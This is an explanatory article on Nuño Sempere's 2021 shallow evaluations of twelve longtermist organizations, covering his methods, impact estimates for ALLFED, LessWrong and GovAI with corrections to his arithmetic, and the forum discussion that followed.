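# Nuño Sempere's shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations

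## What Sempere set out to do and how he did it

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) assessed twelve organizations that work on the long-term future and asked what one would need to know to quantify each one's impact. He posted the evaluations that June on the EA Forum, the main message board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The evaluations are "shallow" because he worked mostly from public information and did not investigate the organizations fully.

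Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. By 2021, longtermists were supporting research institutes, a think tank, lobbyists, a careers service and a web forum, and it was unclear which of these did the most good per dollar.

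Sempere worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019 to study forecasting and epistemics (roughly, how people form beliefs and how they could form better ones). According to the EA Forum's entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, QURI had received over $850,000 from two funders by June 2022. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) recalled that Sempere was on the full-time staff for a few years, and announced that QURI would keep its main software running but do no new research. He listed the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy in 2021, among QURI's past funders. Open Philanthropy also supported several of the organizations that Sempere assessed, so although he was an outsider to each organization, he worked in the same field.

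### Why these organizations are hard to compare

Sempere attempted external evaluation, an assessment by someone who neither runs nor funds the organization. His model was GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, mostly in global health. For a charity that hands out bednets against malaria, an evaluator can count the nets, use randomized trials to estimate how many deaths a thousand nets prevent, and divide by the cost. The result is uncertain, but it is in the same unit for every charity that saves lives, so the evaluator can rank them.

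An outsider can examine an organization's theory of impact, the chain of steps by which it expects its work to improve the world, but nobody can count the extinctions it has averted. For example, one group that Sempere reviewed builds relationships with British parliamentarians, hopes thereby to change British policy, and expects the new policy to protect future generations. An outsider can observe the early steps, such as how many parliamentarians have joined, but not the effect on future generations.

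People disagree about how much this matters. Two years after Sempere's post, Eevee (2023) asked the EA Forum *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* A commenter named CEvans answered that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops, so any evaluation would contain hidden assumptions from the evaluator's worldview. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, thought this was much too strong, since his team can test things like how well it identifies known pathogens in genetic sequencing data. CEvans agreed that it can, but replied that such a test doesn't show how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, how much early detection would reduce the harm, or how large the risk was to begin with. Both seem right about different comparisons. Tests like Kaufman's can compare two detection projects, but comparing a detection project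 with a parliamentary lobby requires guessing at the eventual effects of each.

Jason, another commenter in Eevee's thread, named some conditions for a charity evaluator to work well. The charities need to have a track record and do much the same thing for several years, and the field must not change so fast that last year's review is useless. He thought longtermist groups meet these conditions much less often than health charities do.

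Sempere observed that part of longtermism's appeal is the idea that people may achieve more by working where impact is harder to measure. Someone who accepts this should expect the best organizations to look bad, or at least hard to assess, to an evaluator who relies on measurement.

### The search for a common unit

To rank the twelve organizations, Sempere would have had to express their impact in a single unit. He had initially hoped for a GiveWell-style evaluation "many, many orders of magnitude more uncertain", and he explained in a note why even that could help. Suppose that, with the same resources, organization A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of value and organization B produces between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap from 1 to 1,000, but one should still choose A because its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1,000, compared with about 3 for B.

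It is hard to choose a unit for these evaluations. Sempere considered "quality-adjusted research projects", which would measure how efficiently an organization produces good research, but a project on nuclear winter and a project in moral philosophy probably lead to very different outcomes. He also mentioned the "microtopia", which is one millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist utopia and which oral tradition attributes to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Another option is to use no unit and ask whether a donation's value exceeds a threshold, such as the value of the last and least valuable dollar that Open Philanthropy spends on longtermist work.

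He adopted none of these. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, showed in Eevee's thread what such a calculation might look like. His unit was the "microdoom", a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an existential catastrophe, in his examples one from AI. For a campaign to regulate the training of the most advanced AI models, he guessed a 4% chance of getting a law passed and a one-percentage-point cut in the risk if it passed:

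0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

For a year's work by an average participant in a training program for AI alignment researchers, he guessed that about 3,000 person-years of research had so far solved 1% of the alignment problem (how to make a superintelligent AI pursue what humanity, on reflection, values), and that solving all of it was half of what a good outcome requires:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017, or 1.7 microdooms (Larsen wrote 1.6).

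On these figures the campaign is worth about 240 years of research. The appeal of a common unit is that it allows such comparisons between unlike things. Larsen called both estimates terrible, but better than nothing and easy to improve with ten hours of work on each. Ten hours may not be enough. He noted that a badly made law could do harm and suggested −5% in place of 1%, which changes the campaign's value from 400 microdooms to −2,000. The research estimate treats a share of a solution as an equal reduction in risk, which is correct only if catastrophe is certain without the solution and impossible with it. If the risk at stake were 20%, the year of research would be worth a fifth as much. CEvans raised a similar doubt, asking what it means for alignment to be half of what is necessary.

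### The format and the twelve organizations

Without a unit, Sempere used a more modest method. Each evaluation opens with a statement of how confident he was, followed by questions about that organization, tentative answers, and usually a list of sources. He also made 27 numerical predictions, spread across many of the organizations. He asked twelve questions about the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and one about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Some of his questions have numerical answers in principle, such as the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. Others, such as "Is FHI figuring out important aspects of reality?", would be hard to settle with any amount of data.

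The main text covers nine organizations. Sempere put three more in an appendix because he trusted those evaluations less.

| Organization | What it did in 2021 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Research on feeding people after a global catastrophe | Fairly sure about its model of its own impact, unsure about the quality of its work |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations (APPGFG) | Advocacy in the British Parliament | Very sure that it is cheap, less sure of the rest |
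| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Academic research at Cambridge | His own impression only |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Policy research in Washington, much of it on AI | Fuzzy ideas about its impact, not particularly sure |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Outreach, policy work and grants on existential risk | Uncertain about the basic facts |
| LessWrong | Web forum on rationality and AI alignment | Intuition, with graphs as a check |
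| Rethink Priorities (RP) | Research, with a new longtermist team | Covers the longtermist part only |
| Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance (SILG) | New organization working on governance | Brief and cursory |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | Defers heavily to its own review of itself |
| *Appendix:* Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Research on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale | Confused |
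| *Appendix:* Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Oxford research on humanity's long-run prospects | Too large for a short review, which "arguably shouldn't exist" |
| *Appendix:* Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | Oxford research in philosophy and economics | Uncertain about its value and about his ability to judge it |

The disclaimers in the right-hand column matter because the conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence. A reader who directly compares the conclusion marked "fairly sure" about ALLFED's model with the one that "defers heavily" to 80,000 Hours is comparing a recalculation with a summary of somebody else's work.

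Sempere raised the possibility that it would have been better to ask the same questions of every organization, and suggested headings such as the quality of its leadership and its ability to spot talent. Michael Aird, a researcher and grantmaker, replied that tailored questions made sense because organizations differ in their theories of change and in how they might do great good or harm. He suggested a compromise in which an evaluator fits tailored questions under a few broad headings, such as how important, tractable and neglected the problem is. This would make the evaluations easier to compare, but they would still need a common unit, since "tractable" means something different for a parliamentary group than for a philosophy institute.

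### What he left out, and what it cost

To keep the job manageable, Sempere mostly skipped organizations that already had a reviewer. A writer who goes by Larks published a long review of AI alignment research every year, comparing each organization's output with its budget, so most technical AI safety groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are not among the twelve he evaluated. The post therefore leaves out a large part of longtermism in 2021.

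He also excluded Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and other meta-organizations, which mainly fund or support other people's projects. The distinction is not sharp, since he kept 80,000 Hours, which also works mostly through what other people go on to do. He left out the Qualia Research Institute because he thought its path to impact implausible, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience because he found too little public information on it, and QURI itself because he planned to evaluate it at the end of the year. He was least sure about omitting the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting systems. He did so partly for lack of time and partly because its pathway to impact was "too solid", whereas most of the others were in what he called an "impenetrable fog".

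When a reader asked how long the evaluations had taken, Sempere estimated two weeks to a month, not full time. He regretted not recording the time he spent on each organization. Even a month of full-time work would average less than two working days per organization, including the writing.

Sempere warned readers not to take the evaluations too seriously or use them as they stood for real decisions, because he had made significant errors in earlier posts. By his own count, a post on grants contained two significant mistakes among 24 grants, and another on prize-winning Forum posts had significant errors in at least three of ten. At those rates, the twelve evaluations would contain between one and four serious errors.

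### What the post was for

Forum users received the post warmly in June and July 2021. They gave it 193 points, and one called it "superb work" and wanted more like it. Much of the discussion came from people with first-hand knowledge of an organization, who supplied figures or corrected Sempere's impressions. When one reader asked for a review of the Center for Reducing Suffering, Sempere hesitated because the group was so small that he would almost be evaluating individuals.

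Aird, who disclosed that he worked for two of the organizations in the post, liked it but asked which of six possible purposes it was meant to serve. He doubted that it was meant to advise donors, because longtermist work was less short of money than other causes, the relevant information was more often private, and Sempere had rarely discussed whether an organization could use more funding.

Sempere's main aim was to see whether this sort of evaluation can be done and to share what he learned about doing it. Guiding donations of up to $5,000 was "not an aim I had, but sure, why not". Helping people choose where to work, or giving the organizations feedback, would be welcome side effects. He answered "No, not really" to the suggestion that evaluations might push organizations to work harder or smarter. He added some purposes that Aird had not listed: to show what QURI could do, to learn about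 the field himself, and to improve the tools he used for making many predictions at once.

Sempere was more interested in donations above $50,000, and specifically in the research a donor might commission before giving. He wrote that spending $5,000 to $10,000 on a better version of the post could "plausibly" make a $50,000 donation more than 10–20% better. Since 10–20% of $50,000 is $5,000 to $10,000, the research would then pay for itself, which suggests that this kind of evaluation makes most sense for larger sums. Similarly, Gooen said he was less interested in funding decisions under $1 million than in where talented people and large budgets went.

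Gooen also hoped that QURI would not have to do most of this work. He imagined public evaluations becoming a standard type of blog post, or the job of one or two small organizations. He wanted the evaluators to be independent of the large organizations in the field to reduce bias.

Gooen later gave a further purpose for the post, in a discussion of organizations with problems that outsiders could not see. He argued that groups of almost any quality can look exciting to newcomers, while their poor reputation circulates only among insiders. He suggested public ratings that include negative information as one remedy, and described Sempere's post as partly a test of that idea. This seems slightly at odds with Sempere's "No, not really", but both can be true, because a critical evaluation puts some pressure on its subject once it is public, whether or not the evaluator wanted that.

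## Three attempts to put numbers on impact

Sempere never got the twelve organizations onto one scale, but he did calculate an impact figure for two of them, ALLFED and LessWrong. In 2022 he did the same for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had been a team within FHI when he wrote the evaluations. Each figure combines a few guesses, so a reader can redo the calculation and see which guess matters most.

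### ALLFED against AI risk

ALLFED wants to keep everyone fed after a catastrophe, such as a very large volcanic eruption, that removes 5% or more of the world's calories. Its researchers also study nuclear war, which could block the sun for several years, and look for foods that people could still produce cheaply and in bulk.

ALLFED estimated its impact with a public model built in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges as well as single numbers. The software draws a value from every range, calculates whether money does more good when spent on food or on AI risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The model's "confidence" is the share of draws in which spending on food does more good. That share was about 95% for the next dollar and about 60% for the 100 millionth. A version by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, gave about 100% and 80%.

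Sempere disagreed "pretty heavily" with some of the inputs. With his own inputs, the model gave about 50% for the next dollar and 15% for $100 million. He stood by the 50% but thought the 15% was too low, so at least one of his inputs probably didn't match what he believed.

| | ALLFED's model | Sempere's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | $30 million to $200 million | $50 million to $50 billion |
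| Share of a war's long-term harm that preparation prevents | 3% to 50% | 0% to 5%, later 0% to 15% |
| Chance that the next dollar does more good on food than on AI risk | about 95% | about 50% |
| The same for $100 million | about 60% | about 15% |

Cost accounts for more of the gap than prevented harm, the other input in the table. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of ALLFED's cost range is about $77 million and the midpoint of Sempere's is about $1.6 billion, 20 times as much. With his later figures, the midpoints for prevented harm differ by a factor of two or three. Sempere expected cost overruns, and in his notes he cited the F-35 fighter and the Manhattan Project, which began modestly and ended up costing about $23 billion in 2019 dollars.

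ALLFED's David Denkenberger replied in the comments that the two men had estimated the costs of different things. ALLFED's figure covered research and planning but not scaling up production, because countries would do that after the catastrophe, for example by converting paper factories to make food. He added that production might save money, which the model left out. In a paper he cited, about 10% of people survive without the new foods, and spending on stored food reaches about $90 trillion. If the new foods sell at $2.50 per dry kilogram, 97% survive and spending is about $20 trillion.

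Sempere had been imagining "some serious paranoid preparation", with some factories already running and supply chains in place. For the cheaper plan, he guessed that his estimate of the prevented harm should be perhaps two to ten times lower, since institutions ignore or forget plans. But if a plan costs a twentieth as much and does between a tenth and a half as much good, it does two to ten times as much good per dollar. By his own rough numbers, Denkenberger's point should have raised the 50%, but Sempere gave no new figure.

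He had also misread the 3% to 50%. In the post he took it as a share of humanity's whole future, and thought it very hard to affect that much even in extreme circumstances. It was a share of the harm done by the war. Denkenberger's example was a 10% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next 30 years, a 10% loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens, and preparation that prevents half of that loss:

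0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points of humanity's long-term potential.

Sempere read "preventing 50%" as saving half the value of the future. In the example, it means saving 5% of that value, and only if the war happens. Sempere conceded that he had probably got this wrong, raised his range to 0–15%, and said the correction changed his estimates slightly. He updated his model but not the post, which still gives the earlier figures of 50% and 15%.

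Sempere still found ALLFED's numbers high. He imagined someone in 1980 who had $100 million and knew that a pandemic or a global financial crisis would come within a century, but knew no details. He doubted that this person could have made COVID-19 or the crash of 2008 more than 10% better. Denkenberger answered that the world had already spent billions preparing for pandemics, whereas ALLFED could find no preparation for feeding people through a catastrophe lasting several years. He thinks returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds about the same benefit, so the first money does the most good. This is a fair reply about neglectedness, but it doesn't fully address the worry that a plan written decades ahead will go unused. For that problem, Denkenberger suggested spending part of the money on briefing institutions again as their staff turn over.

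The chance of war is also very uncertain. ALLFED's range was 0.02% to 5% a year, which compounds to between 0.6% and 79% over 30 years. Denkenberger's 10% is close to the logarithmic middle of that 30-year range. Sempere noticed that his guesses about catastrophes changed when he thought about a single year instead of a century, and suspected that he was reluctant to go below 1% even for one year. A 1% yearly chance compounds to 63% over a century, so he mostly worked backwards from his hundred-year guesses.

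Michael Aird had looked at the same estimates and also found it hard to believe that the work was as cost-effective as they implied, although he saw no obvious major flaw. His main reservation was that many of the quantities came from a survey of global catastrophe researchers, and he could not tell how ALLFED had chosen them. He also thought that much of ALLFED's value might come from training its many volunteers, or that ALLFED might do harm by teaching them bad habits, and he asked for more attention to these effects.

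Sempere concluded that the case for some organization in this area was "relatively solid", because his more skeptical inputs still gave work on food an even chance of beating work on AI risk. He was less sure about ALLFED itself, because some colleagues and collaborators had told him that it was not particularly competent, and he wanted independent experts to judge. He also reported that nobody had answered his questions about its budget and staff, and the post still gives the impression that ALLFED ignored him. But Denkenberger could find no such inquiry, and Sempere admitted that he had most likely confused ALLFED's web domain with the .org version, which ALLFED had tried to buy but which was not for sale.

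### Votes as research time at LessWrong

For LessWrong, Sempere wanted to know how much research the site was responsible for, and he used votes as a stand-in. He treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time. Users cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, so:

40,000 ÷ 100 × 2 = 800 researcher-weeks, or 200 months, or about 17 years.

LessWrong had about six full-time staff. Sempere concluded that the site "appears to produce substantially more than one FTE worth of research per FTE", where an FTE (full-time equivalent) is the work of one full-time employee.

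He gave no evidence for the exchange rate, and the result is proportional to it. The result also depends on how many of the posts would have appeared elsewhere without LessWrong, which he called a key question and left open. The table uses his method to recalculate the result, in researcher-years for 2020, with other values of both quantities.

| 100 votes are worth | No posts would have appeared elsewhere | Half would have | Three quarters would have |
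|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One week | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Two weeks (Sempere's rate) | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Four weeks | 33.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |

If none of the posts would have appeared elsewhere, the site's output equals the work of its six staff when 100 votes are worth about three and a half working days. At Sempere's rate, the output falls below that level if more than 64% of the posts would have appeared anyway. Neither condition seems far-fetched. Employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about a quarter of the most highly upvoted posts, and they would presumably have published much of that work elsewhere. But only about 3 of the 14 users who had joined since the start of 2019 and earned more than 500 karma (the site's points) belonged to organizations aligned with effective altruism. The other eleven or so may have had no obvious alternative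 outlet.

Votes have other problems as a measure. If the readership doubled and the posts stayed the same, the estimate of the site's research output would double too. Comparing 17 researcher-years with six staff also leaves out the people who wrote the posts in their own time and did most of the work. Sempere did say that the site seems to "catalyze or facilitate" research, which is a weaker claim than producing it. He mentioned the alternative of asking how much one would pay to have the best posts of 2018 written and collected, or how they compare with FHI's publications from the same year. That would take more work, but it would at least measure the posts' value rather than their popularity.

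One comment on the evaluation described a benefit that the vote count does not measure. Steven Byrnes, posting as steve2152, wrote that he had no idea how he would have got into AI safety without LessWrong. He had a full-time job, young children and no obviously relevant credentials. In 2019 he started writing posts and comments there and got a lot of useful feedback, and by 2021 he was working on AI safety full time. This is one person's account, and people whom the site did not help had less reason to comment. Still, it is direct evidence about what would have happened without LessWrong, which the 40,000 votes do not provide. If the site brought in one such person a year and they all stayed, by the sixth year they would be doing as much work as its six staff.

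### GovAI in basis points

The third calculation concerns GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. It is a worked example in Sempere (2022), *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, which sets it beside a different method, in which researchers compare grants with one another. GovAI's published theory of impact includes getting people into positions where they can put safety strategies into practice, and Sempere turned this into a chain of probabilities. In this chain, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives before 2030, it is built in Britain, and DeepMind is the company that builds it. GovAI's work then raises the chance that it goes well from 50% to 55%.

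| Step | Single figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
| In Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| By DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Rise in the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points |
| **Reduction in existential risk, as printed** | 0.081% | 0.52% |
| **The same, recomputed** | 0.162% | about 0.052% on average |

The single figures are easy to check:

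0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162%.

This is about 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), twice the 8.1 Sempere printed. He probably also multiplied by the initial 50%, which gives exactly 0.081%. That is a mistake, because the rise from 50% to 55% is already the full difference GovAI makes once the other conditions hold.

For the second version, Sempere replaced each figure with a range, which he treated as the 90% interval of a distribution with a long upper tail, cutting off anything above 100%. The product averages about 0.052%, but the printed figure is 0.52%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Sempere remarked that the ranges gave an answer about six times higher than the single figures, and that it was unsurprising for such estimates to differ by a factor of ten. With the arithmetic corrected, the ranges give an answer about three times lower.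 The median is about 0.011%, and the middle 90% of outcomes run from roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%, so a few very favorable cases account for most of the average.

A few lines later the figure becomes 0.72%, which matches neither version. Sempere multiplied it by the researcher Linch Zhang's estimate that longtermists should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each basis point of existential risk removed, which valued GovAI at $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At the same rate, the corrected single figures give $1.6 billion to $16 billion, and the corrected ranges give $0.5 billion to $5 billion. Sempere called GovAI an outstanding opportunity if the estimate was right, because its budget was far smaller than its estimated value. That conclusion easily holds with the corrected figures too. The Open Philanthropy grant in question was for $429,770.

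The estimate depends much more on the five-point rise. Sempere based this figure mostly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, becoming head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, and he called the method very crude. He could imagine a better estimate anywhere from below half a point to above five. His ranges also exclude the possibility that GovAI makes things worse, which Larsen had allowed for in his example of a badly made law. But the chain could understate GovAI's impact, because it counts only one route to impact and leaves out any effect on AI built outside Britain.

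In principle, basis points also allow a comparison with ALLFED. Denkenberger's example came to 50 basis points, well above either figure for GovAI. Replacing his 50% with 7.5%, the middle of Sempere's later range, lowers the result to 7.5 basis points, between GovAI's corrected 5 and 16. Changing this one input can therefore change which organization ranks higher, even before dividing by cost.

Sempere argued that a calculation like this is more legible than a bare comparison of grants, because people can scrutinize and challenge each part. He was right, and his own errors are good evidence, since anyone with a calculator can find the first in under a minute. But errors are only caught if someone checks, and the 2022 write-up still contains three inconsistent figures even though Sempere thanked several people for comments on it. A mistake in the ALLFED evaluation came to light within two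 days because Denkenberger knew the model and had a strong reason to read closely. An organization overrated by a factor of ten has less reason to point out the mistake.

### The 27 predictions

Sempere hoped that judgment built on explicit predictions would be more reliable than judgment alone. Scoring the predictions once the outcomes are known would test this. He recorded his 27 predictions on Foretold, a forecasting platform that QURI had built, using a script that copied them from a document. He preferred it to Metaculus, a larger public platform, because Metaculus takes time to approve questions and he needed only his own forecasts.

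None of the 27 is still in the text of the post. In the archived copy, for example, Sempere writes that he feels fairly positive about the parliamentary group's chances of success, followed by a link to Foretold where the probabilities should be. Foretold had not worked for some time when QURI announced in 2026 that it would formally close the site. Guesstimate, which holds both versions of the ALLFED model, is staying online.

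Scoring a forecast requires the exact question, the probability and the outcome. Some of the outcomes are now settled. For instance, one question in the post was how many people Rethink Priorities would employ on high-quality longtermist research by 2025, though it is unclear from the text whether this was among the 27. But nobody can score the forecasts now without their wording and probabilities, unless QURI still has the data or pictures of the forecasts turn up.

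One forecast from the discussion can still be scored, because Misha Yagudin wrote both the question and his probability in a comment. He gave a 75% chance that Sempere would accept his reading of the phrase "inside view", and in August 2021 Sempere confirmed that the reading was correct. The forecast's Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, is 0.0625. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25.

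## Judging organizations by reading and by reputation

Sempere made no calculations for the other ten organizations. He skimmed their publications and websites, learned what colleagues thought of some of them, and in several cases adopted someone else's judgment. His harshest verdict, on Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was his own.

### Sorting CSER's researchers

A colleague had told Sempere that something "weird" was going on at CSER, and he was surprised to find that he agreed. He skimmed the past research of the people on its team page and sorted them into around 5 who were "aligned", 4 he was uncertain about, and 14 who were "unaligned or unproductive". He left out six support staff.

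Sempere seems to have used "aligned" for researchers whose work he thought valuable for the long-term future. In effective altruism the word usually means sharing the movement's aims, and it has nothing to do with AI alignment here. He wrote that too many people at CSER worked on things that he didn't care much about or didn't expect to be valuable by his own values. His last category combines two complaints, that a researcher is unproductive and that they are unaligned. Anyone can check the first by looking at the researcher's publications, but the second depends on who is judging. For example, CSER has studied volcanic eruptions, which are among the catastrophes that ALLFED prepares for, and Sempere thought the case for that kind of preparation fairly solid. Since he named nobody, readers can't tell where he put the volcano researchers, or find a person he misjudged. He invited readers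 to do their own count from the team page.

Commenters called the assessment of CSER "almost unfairly subjective", and Sempere quoted them in the post. He had also labeled it "Unmitigated inside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) who had just written about how ambiguous that term is, asked what he meant. Sempere explained that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work was valuable and probably knew more about it than he did, so he should have averaged his impression with theirs, but hadn't. Kokotajlo pointed out that this was true of almost every organization in the post. Sempere agreed, but said it stood out here because the evaluation was so negative.

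Averaging seems like a poor remedy anyway. People who run an organization nearly always think it worthwhile, whether or not it is, so their opinion is weak evidence. It would have been more useful to ask CSER's leaders what the 14 were working on and why.

Nobody in the discussion identified themselves as a member of CSER's staff. The closest thing to a reply was *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work*, posted in April 2022 by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at CSER. Maas didn't mention the evaluation, but he argued that much of CSER's work mattered to effective altruists even if they sometimes overlooked it. He described its research on AI, biological risks, environmental collapse and the methods of studying existential risk, as well as its advice to the British government and the UN. CSER (2022) then promoted his overview on its website.

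In the comments on the overview, Sempere wrote that some parts of CSER seemed fairly valuable and others "essentially dead weight". He thought the best work might be worth at least 100 times as much as the worst, and asked whether donors could fund only some of it. Maas replied that he had no well-thought-out ranking, but that donors could and did support particular lines of work.

For a donor, that answer may matter more than the headcount. If each of the 5 aligned researchers produces 100 times as much value as each of the 14, the 14 produce less than 3% of the two groups' combined value but, at equal pay, receive about three quarters of the salaries. A general donation to CSER would then look poor, but a donation restricted to the 5 could look excellent, provided that CSER didn't respond by moving its unrestricted money to everyone else.

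### Borrowed judgments

Sempere read more closely for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. He went through seven testimonies to Congress and its advisory bodies, although in two of them the witness gave a different affiliation. When Open Philanthropy made the grant that founded CSET, it had worried that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation. Sempere found the testimonies mostly careful and nuanced, but wondered whether CSET might come to look partisan, because the two parties disagreed about some of its positions, such as welcoming skilled immigrants from China. He also noted that CSET could grow quickly because it didn't look specifically for effective altruists, at the risk of hiring people who didn't share longtermist aims.

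He couldn't tell from any of this whether CSET had changed any policy, or whether it was a better use of money than the alternatives. On those points he relied on the judgment of Open Philanthropy, which had given CSET $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million at the beginning of 2021. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CSET, he would still guess that its work was valuable, but he would be fairly uncertain whether it was a comparatively good bet.

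This is a reasonable way for one person to form an opinion. Open Philanthropy probably had private information, and Sempere thought that its reasons for believing in a policy strategy might be especially hard to communicate. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting evaluation as further evidence. For example, a donor might think there is an even chance that CSET is a good bet, then raise her odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, when she learns that Open Philanthropy supports it. If she then reads a favorable review and gives it the same weight, she goes to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the reviewer was only repeating Open Philanthropy's opinion, the donor should have stayed at 80%, and Open Philanthropy would learn nothing from the review.

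The damage is limited here because Sempere separated his own view from the one he had borrowed. Open Philanthropy could discount his conclusion and keep his reading of the testimonies, which was a small independent check on something it had worried about.

Charity evaluators also defer to one another. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommends the British parliamentary group that Sempere reviewed. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had also recommended the group. Its *APPG for Future Generations* explains that it did so because of Founders Pledge's evaluation, so the two recommendations were not independent.

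Sempere judged FHI mostly by its status, which he called a "lagging indicator" of impact. FHI had no recent annual review to start from, and its teams had such different purposes that he thought they needed separate evaluations. He already strongly expected FHI's people to be "committed longtermists doing thoughtful work", and browsing their publications hardly changed his mind.

Sempere had evaluated CSER in much the same way, but he began with a colleague's hint that something was off. Both institutes did wide-ranging academic work that he could only skim, so it is hard to tell how much the difference between his verdicts came from the research and how much from his starting point. The difference also affected a third evaluation, in which he wrote that he would be more excited about the parliamentary group if its outside advisers came mostly from FHI rather than CSER.

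For 80,000 Hours, Sempere relied on the organization's self-review, which was obviously biased but included some awkward admissions. 80,000 Hours measured its impact mostly by counting people who had changed their career plans, though it thought these changes captured only a minority of its value. Sempere compared this to looking for one's keys under the streetlight. If most of the impact came from spreading ideas, 80,000 Hours was mostly measuring the wrong thing. He ended up uncertain about the value of the organization's plans to expand.

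### The parliamentary group, step by step

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations had the clearest theory of impact of the ten organizations, or at least the one Sempere examined most fully. In such groups, members of both houses of Parliament meet informally, without formal powers. This one also researched policy. Its theory was that parliamentary relationships would lead to new policy, and Sempere added that other European countries might then follow Britain's example.

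The group's early steps had gone well. It had grown to 75 parliamentarians and had successfully lobbied the House of Lords to set up a one-year committee on how Britain prepares for risks. By its own account, it had not yet changed any government policy. Sempere thought the weak point was that longtermists had a few modest proposals but no ambitious agenda. He therefore valued the group mainly as preparation. If someone developed an agenda later, the group would give them a head start of more than two years in Parliament and knowledge of what was politically possible.

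He considered three ways in which it could do harm:

- It might "poison the well", meaning that a clumsy first encounter with longtermism could put politicians off later. He thought this unlikely, and worth risking for an earlier start.
- Its leaders might be good lobbyists but unable to run a staff of, say, 20. This would matter only if the group grew a lot.
- It might discourage a more capable person from starting something better. This worried him more, but he thought that effective altruism had too few policy experts for the best ones to be crowded out.

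The group spent only about $40,000 in 2020, for one full-time employee. Sempere wrote that it would be at the top of his list if it wanted to grow and had found someone to hire. Its spending was low partly because its pay was low. Paying its staff what they could have earned elsewhere would have roughly doubled its spending.

Sam Hilton, who had done most of the group's work in 2019 and 2020, later recalled in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (posting as weeatquince, 2025) that money was short in January 2021 and that he had failed to raise enough to expand. The next month he was offered another job, and he cut his time to one day a week, managing a junior employee. So when Sempere asked in June whether the leadership could cope with a much larger organization, the person who had been running it had mostly left. The group's low budget impressed Sempere,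 but it was also a sign of trouble. He had listed a question about whether lack of funding was holding the group back, but he never answered it directly.

### What insiders added

Sempere was surprised by how small FHI's biosecurity team was and suggested that failing to expand it might be a mistake. David Manheim, who worked with the team as a contractor, replied that it was larger than it looked from its web page. He said it worked with summer fellows, Oxford doctoral students and people at other organizations, and had recently brought in others who weren't yet listed. Sempere had himself noticed that many of the organizations had affiliates who might be part-time or work mainly elsewhere. His count of CSER's researchers also came from a team page, but nobody corrected it.

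Michael Aird, who had spent three months at CLR as a summer fellow, disputed the impression that it was "fairly disconnected" from other longtermist groups. He listed several people who had moved between CLR and places like FHI and GovAI. He also answered one of Sempere's main questions, whether CLR's research matters only to people who especially prioritize preventing suffering. Aird does not prioritize this himself, but he thought all the research under way during his stay would probably matter to other longtermists if it mattered to anyone, partly because much of the AI work might also reduce extinction risk. Another former fellow said joining the program was probably the best career decision he had made. Ozzie Gooen welcomed these accounts but warned that people with bad experiences were less likely to post. Aird agreed and added that current employees might stay silent for fear of looking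 defensive.

Commenters had thought CLR's expected 2021 budget of $1.83 million surprisingly large. Sempere compared CLR with 80,000 Hours, which had a budget of about $3 million and 19 full-time staff. CLR expected to have 13.7 full-time staff, so its budget came to about $134,000 per person, less than the $158,000 at 80,000 Hours.

Sempere thought Rethink Priorities' longtermist team was so small that evaluating it would mean evaluating individuals. Linch Zhang, one of its researchers, expected the team's employees to do about 1.9 full-time years of work in 2021, or about 3 including paid interns and one volunteer. He added that the internships were meant more to train the interns and their managers than to produce research.

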